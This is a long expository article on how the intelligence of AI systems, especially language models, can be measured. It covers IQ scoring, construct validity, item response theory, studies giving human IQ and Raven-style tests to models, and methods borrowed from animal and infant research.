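# Measuring Intelligence in AI Systems Without Relying on Language or a Single Score

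## Intelligence tests, quotients and what validity means

Researchers measure the intelligence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it tasks, scoring what it does, and inferring from the scores how well it reasons, learns or solves problems. Psychologists have tested people this way since the early twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary for judging AI tests comes from them. They have disagreed from early on about what an intelligence test measures.

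Many of the AI systems that researchers now test are language models. A language model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers set by training it on a large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The program writes an answer to a question by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers also train it to follow instructions, and many current models can process images and operate other software.

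Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is called an item. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. One of their examples is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Researchers infer the reasoning from the answers. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare this with an intelligence test, with the model as the test taker and the benchmark's data as the questions.

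### From mental age to deviation IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test out of 30 items of increasing complexity, according to New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*. In one item, the child had to supply words left out of a text. Testers expressed the result as a mental age, so a child who did as well as the average five-year-old had a mental age of five, whatever the child's real age.

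Mental age alone does not show whether a child is ahead or behind, since a mental age of eight is ordinary at eight and remarkable at five. The German psychologist William Stern therefore divided mental age by chronological age. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, explained that he wanted an "intellectual constant", a figure that would hold steady while the child's actual performance rose with the years. In his version a child exactly at the normal level for its age gets 1. Testers later multiplied by 100:

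IQ = (mental age ÷ chronological age) × 100

A ten-year-old with a mental age of twelve has an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 120.

The formula works only while mental age and real age rise together. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring put the average age at which test performance stops improving at about fourteen. Applied literally, the formula would then give an average person a quotient of 50 at age 28 and 35 at age 40. Testers avoided this by dividing every adult's mental age by the same fixed number of years. Even so, when US army psychologists reported that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen, people took it as a national disgrace. Boring replied that nobody minded Americans having the average height of twenty-year-olds.

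The psychologist David Wechsler pioneered a different score, the deviation IQ, which does without mental age. It gives a person's standing in a norm group, the population whose scores give an individual's score its meaning:

IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − m) ÷ s

Here x is the person's raw score, m is the mean score of the norm group, and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread around the mean. Suppose one age group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 8. Someone in that group with 58 points has z = 1 and an IQ of 115. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Macmillan's *Deviation IQ Scores on the WAIS* explains that the 100 and the 15 are conventions, which testers chose so that the new scores would look like the old quotients.

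A deviation IQ shows where a person's score falls relative to other people's. If everybody in the norm group improved by the same number of points, nobody's IQ would change. The encyclopedia entry *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* describes norm samples meant to represent the population of the United States. A machine does not belong to that population, so it is unclear what a deviation IQ would mean for it.

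### Verbal and performance tests

Wechsler's adult test gave three quotients: a verbal IQ, a performance IQ and a full-scale IQ combining the two. Verbal subtests require answers in words, such as saying what a word means or how two things are alike. Performance subtests require an action, such as arranging coloured blocks to copy a printed pattern in the Block Design subtest. The fourth edition, published in 2008, replaced the verbal and performance IQs with narrower scores. Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, lists verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning and processing speed among them, alongside the full-scale score.

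A performance test can still depend on language. The person answers without words, but the examiner usually explains the task aloud, and a person who doesn't understand the explanation will do badly. Some examiners have instead used pantomime to show what they want done.

### What the tests test

In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann asked readers to imagine a committee ordered to devise an athletics test that would take no more than an hour and measure the true athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. He wrote that this order would be no more ambitious than the claims of many intelligence testers.

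Boring claimed much less when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." This is an operational definition, which identifies a quantity with the procedure that measures it. He offered it as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and he regretted that they had not picked a more technical word. They could extend it using correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Boring noted that tests of arithmetic, verbal relations and logical relations correlate with one another, though not very highly. He explained this by a common factor in all the tests and a special ability in each. He also mentioned competent army surgeons who rated low on the tests. He thought they had the knowledge and skill but had acquired it later than others.

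Stopping at Boring's starting point is a problem because we could then never be wrong about what a test measures. Two tests that rank people differently would define two intelligences, and asking which was the better measure would make no sense. The same problem arises when a benchmark's makers define reasoning as a high score on their benchmark.

### Reliability, validity and constructs

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity, roughly, is the degree to which the result means what the testers take it to mean. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed the two on one continuum. Agreement between two attempts to measure a trait is reliability when the methods are as similar as possible, and validity when they are as different as possible. A reasoning test with long,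 dense questions may be reliable but a poor measure of reasoning, because it may put the same people in the same order month after month by picking out the good readers.

In the early 1950s, psychologists mostly validated a test against a criterion, an outcome they already cared about. For example, an employer can check whether a block test predicts good work, even if the employer has no interest in blocks. Predictive validity is agreement with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity is agreement with one measured at about the same time. Content validity applies when testers can define the whole domain, such as the words in a spelling course, and draw the test items from it systematically.

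None of this helps when no one accepts any criterion or domain as adequate. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses that case. There, a construct is an attribute that psychologists cannot observe directly but postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct that the test names.

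Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct, such as proneness to anxiety, to other constructs and to observable facts. A construct has meaning only through its place in this network, and some of the laws must involve observable facts.

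The network can also justify trusting a test over the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch and accepted the thermometer because it agreed with touch, but they now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Binet's test likewise survived at first because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists asked what was distorting the teachers' judgment or the child's schoolwork.

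Another of their examples concerns tests without language. A psychologist tries out seven subtests of intelligence. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch do not correlate with them. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. This fits the observation that people with low scores express their ideas badly and misread complicated directions. Then a block-design test with pantomime instructions is found to load heavily on the same common factor, which casts doubt on the purely linguistic interpretation. The earlier evidence had fitted that interpretation because every successful subtest had used words.

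A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The test may not measure the construct, the theory around the construct may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed, and the result alone does not show which. A tester determined to defend the test can always blame the theory. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changes the test or the theory after a failure to gather new data before arguing for the new version.

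They also warned against expecting a single coefficient of construct validity. At best one can set bounds. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with success on a laboratory problem that does call for creativity, then at least 36 percent seems relevant. The true share lies somewhere between 36 and 84 percent. (Boring had read a correlation of 60 percent as 60 percent intelligence, without squaring.)

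### Agreement, and the right disagreement

Campbell and Fiske turned this into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Scores have convergent validity if they agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with measures of different constructs.

Older data did poorly in such a table. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, courtesy and honesty correlated .74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores reflected the method of measurement much more than the trait.

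The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed because it correlated too strongly with another test. Campbell and Fiske found that three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. But the humour subtest correlated .48 with reading comprehension from a separate test of mental alertness, and recognition of mental states correlated .47 with vocabulary. These two subtests were more closely related to ordinary verbal tests than to the other social intelligence subtests, so the figures did not support treating social intelligence as a separate dimension.

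Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* divides the ways a test can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, and it can make scores too low or too high. A history test written in difficult prose underestimates how much history weak readers know, while a sight-reading exam overestimates the skill of a musician who has already practised the piece. Messick thought every assessment has both faults to some degree, and he acknowledged that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", so a test of that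 should include it.

### Where validity lies

Psychologists still disagree about what validity applies to. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that it applies to how people interpret and use scores, so the same test may support one conclusion but not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to benchmarks in four steps: stating the inference, stating the conditions under which it would hold, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

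*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, and a test cannot be valid for an attribute that does not exist, however many favourable correlations it has.

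Borsboom and colleagues ask for proof of existence and causation that psychologists can rarely supply, and their definition gives test makers little guidance about how to proceed. Kane's account gives plenty of guidance but uses "validity" to cover both whether a score means what people say it means and whether they ought to use it as they do. For example, a score may accurately measure someone's reading but be a bad reason to refuse that person a job. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, regards score meaning and score use as incompatible concerns.

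Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's group explaining what validity is and Kane explaining how to argue for it. That seems right for claims that name an attribute, but some claims do not need one. The share of benchmark items that a model gets wrong is enough to estimate the share it would get wrong on new items from the same source, if the test items are numerous, were sampled independently from that source and played no part in building the model. The claim that a model reasons well goes further and needs evidence that the items call for reasoning. For Borsboom and colleagues, the model must also have such an attribute, and the attribute must help produce the answers.

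### Scales and the item response model

A score's scale determines how it can be used. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so one value can be described as twice another.

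IQ is not a ratio scale. An IQ of 0 would be 6⅔ standard deviations below the mean, not an absence of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. IQ is probably not an interval scale either, because the formula does not guarantee that the step from 100 to 115 covers as much ability as the step from 130 to 145.

This matters when averaging scores. Suppose system A scores 1 and 9 on two tests, and system B scores 4 and 5. A leads, with a mean of 5 against 4.5. If the scores are only ordinal, we could just as well use their square roots, which keep the same order on each test. The means are then 2 for A and about 2.12 for B, so B leads.

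Item response theory offers one way towards an interval scale. It is a family of models that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together, from the record of right and wrong answers. In the simplest, the one-parameter model, the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(b − θ))

where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. For a test taker with θ = 1.5 and an item with b = 0.5, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72, wherever on the scale the test taker starts, and in that sense the units are equal. The zero remains arbitrary, since adding 10 to every θ and every b changes no prediction.

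All this holds only if the statistical model fits the answers. The model assumes that the answers depend on a single ability and that each item has the same difficulty for everyone. A test taker who has seen an item before violates the second assumption, and so may a language model whose training text included the item.

A good fit also does not establish what θ is. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that using such models consistently requires treating θ as something real. They added that a model of differences between individuals does not show what causes any one individual's answers, and that finding this out requires modeling the processes inside that individual. Likewise, a θ estimated by comparing a language model with other systems shows where it stands among them, but not how it arrives at its answers.

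## Human intelligence tests given to AI systems

Programmers have written software to solve intelligence-test questions since the 1960s, when T. G. Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles. Language models now attempt such tests without having been programmed for them, and researchers sometimes convert the results into an IQ. Interpreting that IQ as a psychologist would interpret a person's assumes that the model can be ranked among the people whose scores set the test's norms, and that its answers depend on the same ability as theirs.

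An AI system's score can be compared with human scores only if the system took the same test, which is often impossible. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) adapted the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test by turning its verbal and visual material into text prompts. It gave the perceptual reasoning subtests only to models that could process images. It could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model, because that requires a processing speed score, which no model had.

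### The norm group and an IQ of 200

A deviation IQ is a rank among people. If a model gets as many points as a person with an IQ of 125, it has done better on that test than about 95 percent of the norm group. That much is a fact about the test. At the top of the scale even this reading fails. For an IQ of 200,

z = (200 − 100) ÷ 15 ≈ 6.67

In a normal distribution, about one person in 76 billion has an IQ of 200 or higher. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so we should expect nobody to score that high, and the highest-ranking person would have an IQ of about 195. Real norm groups are much smaller. In a sample of 2,000 people, we should expect one person to reach about 149, and any higher score comes from extending the bell curve beyond the people tested.

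Suppose one machine solves problems that no person can solve, and another solves much harder ones. Nobody in the norm group has a score that could separate the two machines, so an examiner who gave the first 200 and the second 250 would be taking both numbers from an assumed curve. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, made the same point with IQs of 20 and 524, and thought it unclear what either would mean for a machine.

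Norming the test on machines instead would not help much. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) called the notion of an average machine "ridiculous" because machines form no natural population and programmers can make them behave in almost any way. If someone made a thousand copies of a weak model and added them to the norm group, every other model's IQ would rise even though none of those models had changed.

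### Measurement invariance between people and machines

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the same construct in the same way in two populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead", apply a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

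F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score on an item, ξ (xi) is the attribute the item should measure, y is some level of that attribute, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. Once we know a test taker's level, knowing the group as well must not help us predict the score. If 70 percent of people at a certain level of reasoning solve an item, 70 percent of the machines at that level must solve it too. The two groups may still have very different averages.

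Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers fit a model of the answers in each group and compare the results. In the simplest version,

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the expected score when ξ is zero, λ (the factor loading) is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of the attribute, and ε is everything else. If α is higher for machines, the item is easier for them than for equally able people, perhaps because they have seen it before. If λ is lower for machines, the item tells us less about the attribute in them.

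Sühr and colleagues examined a personality item that asks people to rate how inventive they are. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness accounts for 36 percent (.60 squared) of the variation in the answers. When the team gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was .25, or about 6 percent of the variation. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

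This example shows how to run the check, but it does not establish the result for intelligence tests because it concerns personality. Also, a hundred runs of one model differ only through randomness in how the model picks its words, not in their whole histories as a hundred people do. Sühr and colleagues themselves call treating a model as a population disputable.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares language models' answers to the same benchmark items in English and in translation. On a set of mathematics problems in ten other languages, an average of 48 percent of the items differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, with a mean shift of 1.14 units on the difficulty scale. In the one-parameter item response model, a shift of that size changes a language model's chance of solving an item from one half to about a quarter or three quarters,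 depending on the direction of the shift. A language model's score can therefore depend on the language of the test.

### Why the same score may have different causes

One possible cause is familiarity. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence in terms of novel tasks and hold that a test taker should ideally not even know what type of question is coming. A language model's training data may include thousands of IQ puzzles with their solutions. Gignac and Szodorai therefore considered the evidence at the time stronger for "artificial achievement" or expertise than for artificial intelligence. People also prepare for tests, but Besold and colleagues note that practice improves human scores only to a limited extent, while a programmer can build a system that does nothing except score well on IQ tests.

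AI systems may also fail different items than people do. People who solve the hard items in a test usually solve the easy ones, so a total score gives a fair idea of which items a person got right. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that one can program a machine to fail the easy items and solve the hard ones. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models' answers can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national examination with 1,031 items, ten models systematically underestimated how difficult the items were.

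Machines also lack the development that people share. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test has a body, eyesight or some substitute for it, and years of childhood spent learning to talk and handle objects. Test makers rely on this background without testing it. We can safely assume that a person who solves difficult matrices can also count a few overlapping shapes, but we cannot assume this of a machine. Some of the correlations behind human tests may also not hold for machines. People who react faster in choice tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but Besold and colleagues doubt that we should expect this of machines, whose speed depends on their hardware.

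### What language models have scored

Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, gave 18 models a test suite with 14 verbal, numerical and visual sections. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, so the scores are for an earlier generation of systems. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, adds that the suite is self-scoring and dates from 1996, and that the team set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

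The smallest models, with about seven billion parameters, had estimated IQs between 89 and 110, and the largest had estimated IQs between 111 and 131. The leading models had an IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly and 53 percent of the numerical ones. No model scored above 20 percent on finding missing numbers, and every model scored zero on counting the shapes hidden in an overlapping figure.

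Petrova presents these as tests of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. That description fits the matrices better than the synonym questions, which mostly test vocabulary. One would expect a system trained on huge amounts of text to get a high verbal score, whether or not it reasons well. The suite had also been in print for many years before the models existed, so its questions may have been in some models' training data.

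The team's IQ estimates also depended on a model's instructions and on the other models it worked with, so they do not measure the model alone. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, balanced and precise modes, which used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode reached an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. In a further experiment, small models improved when a large model criticised their answers, and large models got worse when the critic was small.

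In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California tested 24 multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In a Raven item, the test taker sees a grid of patterns with one piece missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Cohen (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?*, reports that the open-source models did very badly, while GPT-4V, an image-reading version of GPT-4, did relatively well but was "far from perfect".

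Later models have improved unevenly. In *IQBench* (2025), several scores on tasks such as number series and syllogisms exceeded 80 percent, but all the models struggled with advanced spatial reasoning. *VRIQ* (2026) covers 21 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those three averaged 53.1 percent on its abstract visual items, and their average ranged from 34.6 to 72.2 percent across the five categories.

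### Taking the words out

Raven's matrices contain no words, which removes the advantage that a language model's vocabulary gives it on verbal questions. But the model has to extract the shapes from an image, so it may fail because of poor perception even if it could have worked out the rule. This makes perception a new source of construct-irrelevant variance in a test of reasoning.

The Southern California team replaced the images with detailed written descriptions to test whether poor perception caused the errors. Many models still failed, so perception could not explain all of them. Prompting the models to reason step by step, with hints, improved performance by up to 100 percent, so the original scores had also depended on how the researchers worded the request.

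Other researchers have converted matrix puzzles into text from the start. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced the patterns with grids of digits that language models could complete. This version only "arguably" preserves the reasoning that the visual puzzle requires. To compare how people and models solve it, researchers need to count correct answers and also check whether errors and response times change in the same way as the problems become more complex.

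*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) discusses SME/CogSketch, a program that models how people compare structures. The program solved 44 of 48 Raven items, and the four it missed were among the six that people find hardest. This match in errors supports the view that the program solves matrices somewhat as people do, but it does not show that the program has the other abilities we expect of a person with that score.

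Removing the words did not solve the validity problem. The norm group still consists of people, the models may have encountered this type of puzzle in training, and changing the format has not established measurement invariance.

### The case against human tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems a battery of IQ tests, starting with Watson, the IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a far simpler program had already done well. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had described a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, with a list of 25,143 words. It looked for a few kinds of pattern, such as arithmetic progressions or the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, in which each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. It beat the human average of 100 on some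 tests, even though the researchers gave it the score expected from random guessing on question types it could not handle.

Nobody thought the program was intelligent. Detterman's committee could have picked tests that it would fail, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that this would turn the battery into a CAPTCHA, like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The examiners would have to replace the tests every time programs improved, and the tests would measure how human a system is. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises a more general form of the same worry, that developers who know the tasks can work out the solution themselves and write it into the program.

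This argument is weaker when applied to a language model that was not designed for IQ tests. It still shows that a high score does not imply broad ability in a machine, even if it usually does in a person. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo noted that series completion is closely related to the general factor in humans yet easy to program, so human correlations are a poor guide to what else a machine can do when it succeeds at a task.

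Sühr and colleagues add that many comparisons were unlikely to contradict the claim they are supposed to support. On a personality scale from 1 to 5, human averages lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, and a model that always picks the same option can score close to them once the scorer reverses the negatively worded items. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence of a similar trait. They want researchers to define constructs suited to AI systems and validate new tests for them. Their title goes further than their argument, though. They show that human tests need new validation before anyone interprets an AI score as a human trait, and such validation might succeed for some abilities.

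Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading theory of human abilities, is fundamentally incompatible with language models, but the paper does not establish this. Its first "theorem" is that any general factor in language models is a function of four things, including correlations in the training data, and shares nothing with the human general factor. Reddy does not specify the function or offer a proof.

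An "impossibility theorem" gives a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ that eight models would all get perfect scores on a 50-item test, but this assumes that every model answers every item by tossing a coin. The models would all get perfect scores if the questions were easy and they knew the answers, or if the scorer had a bug.

A bug seems quite likely. Reddy scored answers both by exact match and by having another model judge whether they contained the right idea. In his example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris, which fails the exact match but passes the judge's check. His results for knowledge questions show the reverse, with exact-match scores of 100 percent and judge scores between 25 and 62 percent. The printed instructions to the judge also assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers. Until someone explains these contradictions,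 we cannot use the data to determine whether human ability theory applies to language models.

### The case for a human reference

Abdelkarim and colleagues defend IQ tests as a standardised benchmark for tracking language models against human norms over time. The comparison has practical uses, such as judging which human tasks a system could take over. Despite their doubts about validity, Besold and colleagues thought the tests useful to AI research if people interpret the scores cautiously, because researchers can learn from finding out what a system lacks when it fails.

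A test can also predict something without measuring the same construct in people and AI systems, just as the previous section's imaginary test X could predict sweating palms whatever it measured. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite evidence that human and AI errors correlate if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, performance falls as measured difficulty rises. Sühr and colleagues are more doubtful about predictions across tasks. They argue that a model may match people on one task but not on another, because the model and people learned from different data.

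Romero and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, propose to keep people as the reference but to replace the single IQ with separate scales for different abilities. They place an item on its scale by the share p of the world's population that would solve it:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that 1 percent of people can solve is at level 2, and one that 0.1 percent can solve is at level 3. The team estimates the base for each ability from data. Comparing a model with the world population is an improvement on comparing it with whichever students or online workers were available, but a language model estimates the world figures from the results of smaller samples, taking into account age, schooling and other differences. The team checked this method by predicting the results of whole samples from groups within them, which is a much smaller extrapolation than from a sample to the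 world.

The formula also works only for items that somebody can solve. With eight billion people and a base of 10, an item that exactly one person can solve is at about level 9.9, the highest finite level. If nobody can solve an item, p is zero and L has no finite value.

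## Testing minds without language: methods from animal and infant research

Animals and young infants cannot follow spoken instructions or explain their answers, so psychologists infer their abilities from what they do. Comparative psychologists, who study cognition in nonhuman animals, and developmental psychologists, who study how abilities emerge in children, design tasks that subjects can work out for themselves, often through rewards. They then try to rule out ways to succeed without the ability being tested. AI researchers have begun to borrow these tasks and methods.

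### Language and thought

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that thinking doesn't depend on language. If it did, a test without language would miss most of what we call intelligence. Some people who have lost almost all language to brain damage can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and solve logic problems, while other people speak fluently but reason poorly. Psychologists call this a double dissociation: each ability can fail while the other survives, so they infer that the two rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the regions that respond strongly to sentences respond little to arithmetic.

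Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, make a similar distinction for AI between knowing the rules and patterns of a language and using the language to get things done, which also takes reasoning and knowledge of the world. A language model may be almost perfect at the first and bad at the second, so its fluency is weak evidence that it reasons well.

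Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object to barring language from a test of general intelligence. They accept that some reasoning, such as reasoning about shapes in space, is not linguistic. But they argue that everything a visual puzzle is about is visible to the solver, while much of science and mathematics concerns things nobody can see, such as natural selection or a random variable. They also cite the leading theory of human abilities, which divides fluid reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts. A test built only from figures mostly covers the inductive part, so if it claims to measure reasoning in general, it leaves out much of what it claims to measure, a flaw called construct underrepresentation.

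The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they define "language" differently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou include any system of symbols with rules for combining them, such as algebra or formal logic. The brain evidence concerns languages such as English. A person with severe aphasia who can still do algebra has lost language only in this narrower sense. The brain evidence therefore supports testing reasoning without English, but it doesn't show that a test without any symbols could still cover abstract thought.

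Fairness is a separate reason to test without words. In the First World War, the US Army wanted tests for recruits who were illiterate or foreign-born, whose scores on a verbal test would have reflected their English. A language model's score on a visual test can instead reflect poor perception, as with the Raven-type puzzles. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare this to giving a visual test to a person with impaired sight.

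### Clever Hans and blind controls

Clever Hans was a German horse who became famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers. Observers first suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 lecture to AI researchers.

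The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans by varying the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans kept tapping until the questioner's expression changed. The questioners didn't know they were giving a signal, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

Removing the trainer had ruled out fraud by the trainer, but any other questioner who knew the answer still supplied the signal. A blind control removes the signal by using a questioner who does not know the answer. If the horse can calculate, it should answer just as well.

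Researchers can run a similar control on a language model by making the task impossible. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner must get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. A model could answer from word statistics alone, since people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes a 2021 experiment by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who changed such sentences into nonsense that people would not be expected to resolve. The language model RoBERTa still chose the right answer at least 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It had scored above 80 percent on the original challenge in some cases, so at least part of that success evidently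 required no understanding of the scene.

### Transfer tests and Morgan's canon

A subject can also succeed by memorising. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, recommend that AI researchers learn from how comparative psychologists have dealt with this problem. The draft they submitted for review describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then, after a delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They got more than 90 percent right, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than learning to pick the matching one.

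A transfer test separates these explanations by showing the animal new pictures. An animal that has learned to match will still choose correctly, while one that has memorised particular pictures will have to guess. The number of training pictures also affects what an animal learns. Rane and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigeons memorised their responses when trained on 24 pictures but switched to a general rule when trained on larger sets of up to 768.

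Controlling for one shortcut sometimes introduces another. To find out whether macaques respond to the number of items in a picture, researchers must make sure that more items don't also mean more black ink. But if they keep the total area of ink constant, pictures with more items have smaller ones, and a monkey could respond to size instead. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without attending to number.

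More than one explanation may remain after the controls. Comparative psychologists have often chosen between them using Morgan's canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. In practice, the lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to connect two events or repeats whatever has been rewarded.

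Rane and colleagues treat the canon as a preference for the simplest explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that philosophers have criticised this reading because it is often unclear which of two explanations is simpler. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that chimpanzees' behaviour in many experiments could be explained either by one ability to understand what others see and want, or by a different learned rule for each experiment. The first explanation involves a "higher" ability but needs fewer assumptions.

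According to Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, Morgan rejected simplicity as the criterion for choosing between explanations of behaviour. He justified his canon, which favours explanations that use lower mental faculties, by arguing that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature. Language models did not evolve, so this argument does not apply to them. The reason to suspect that a language model has memorised its answers is instead the size of its training text.

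### A worked example: object permanence

Object permanence is the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that infants lack it until about nine months, because younger infants don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth.

Searching requires more than object permanence. The infant must also remember the toy and coordinate several movements to uncover and grasp it. Piaget's observation could therefore mean that younger infants don't know the toy still exists, or that they know but can't carry out the search. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a response that even a very young infant can make.

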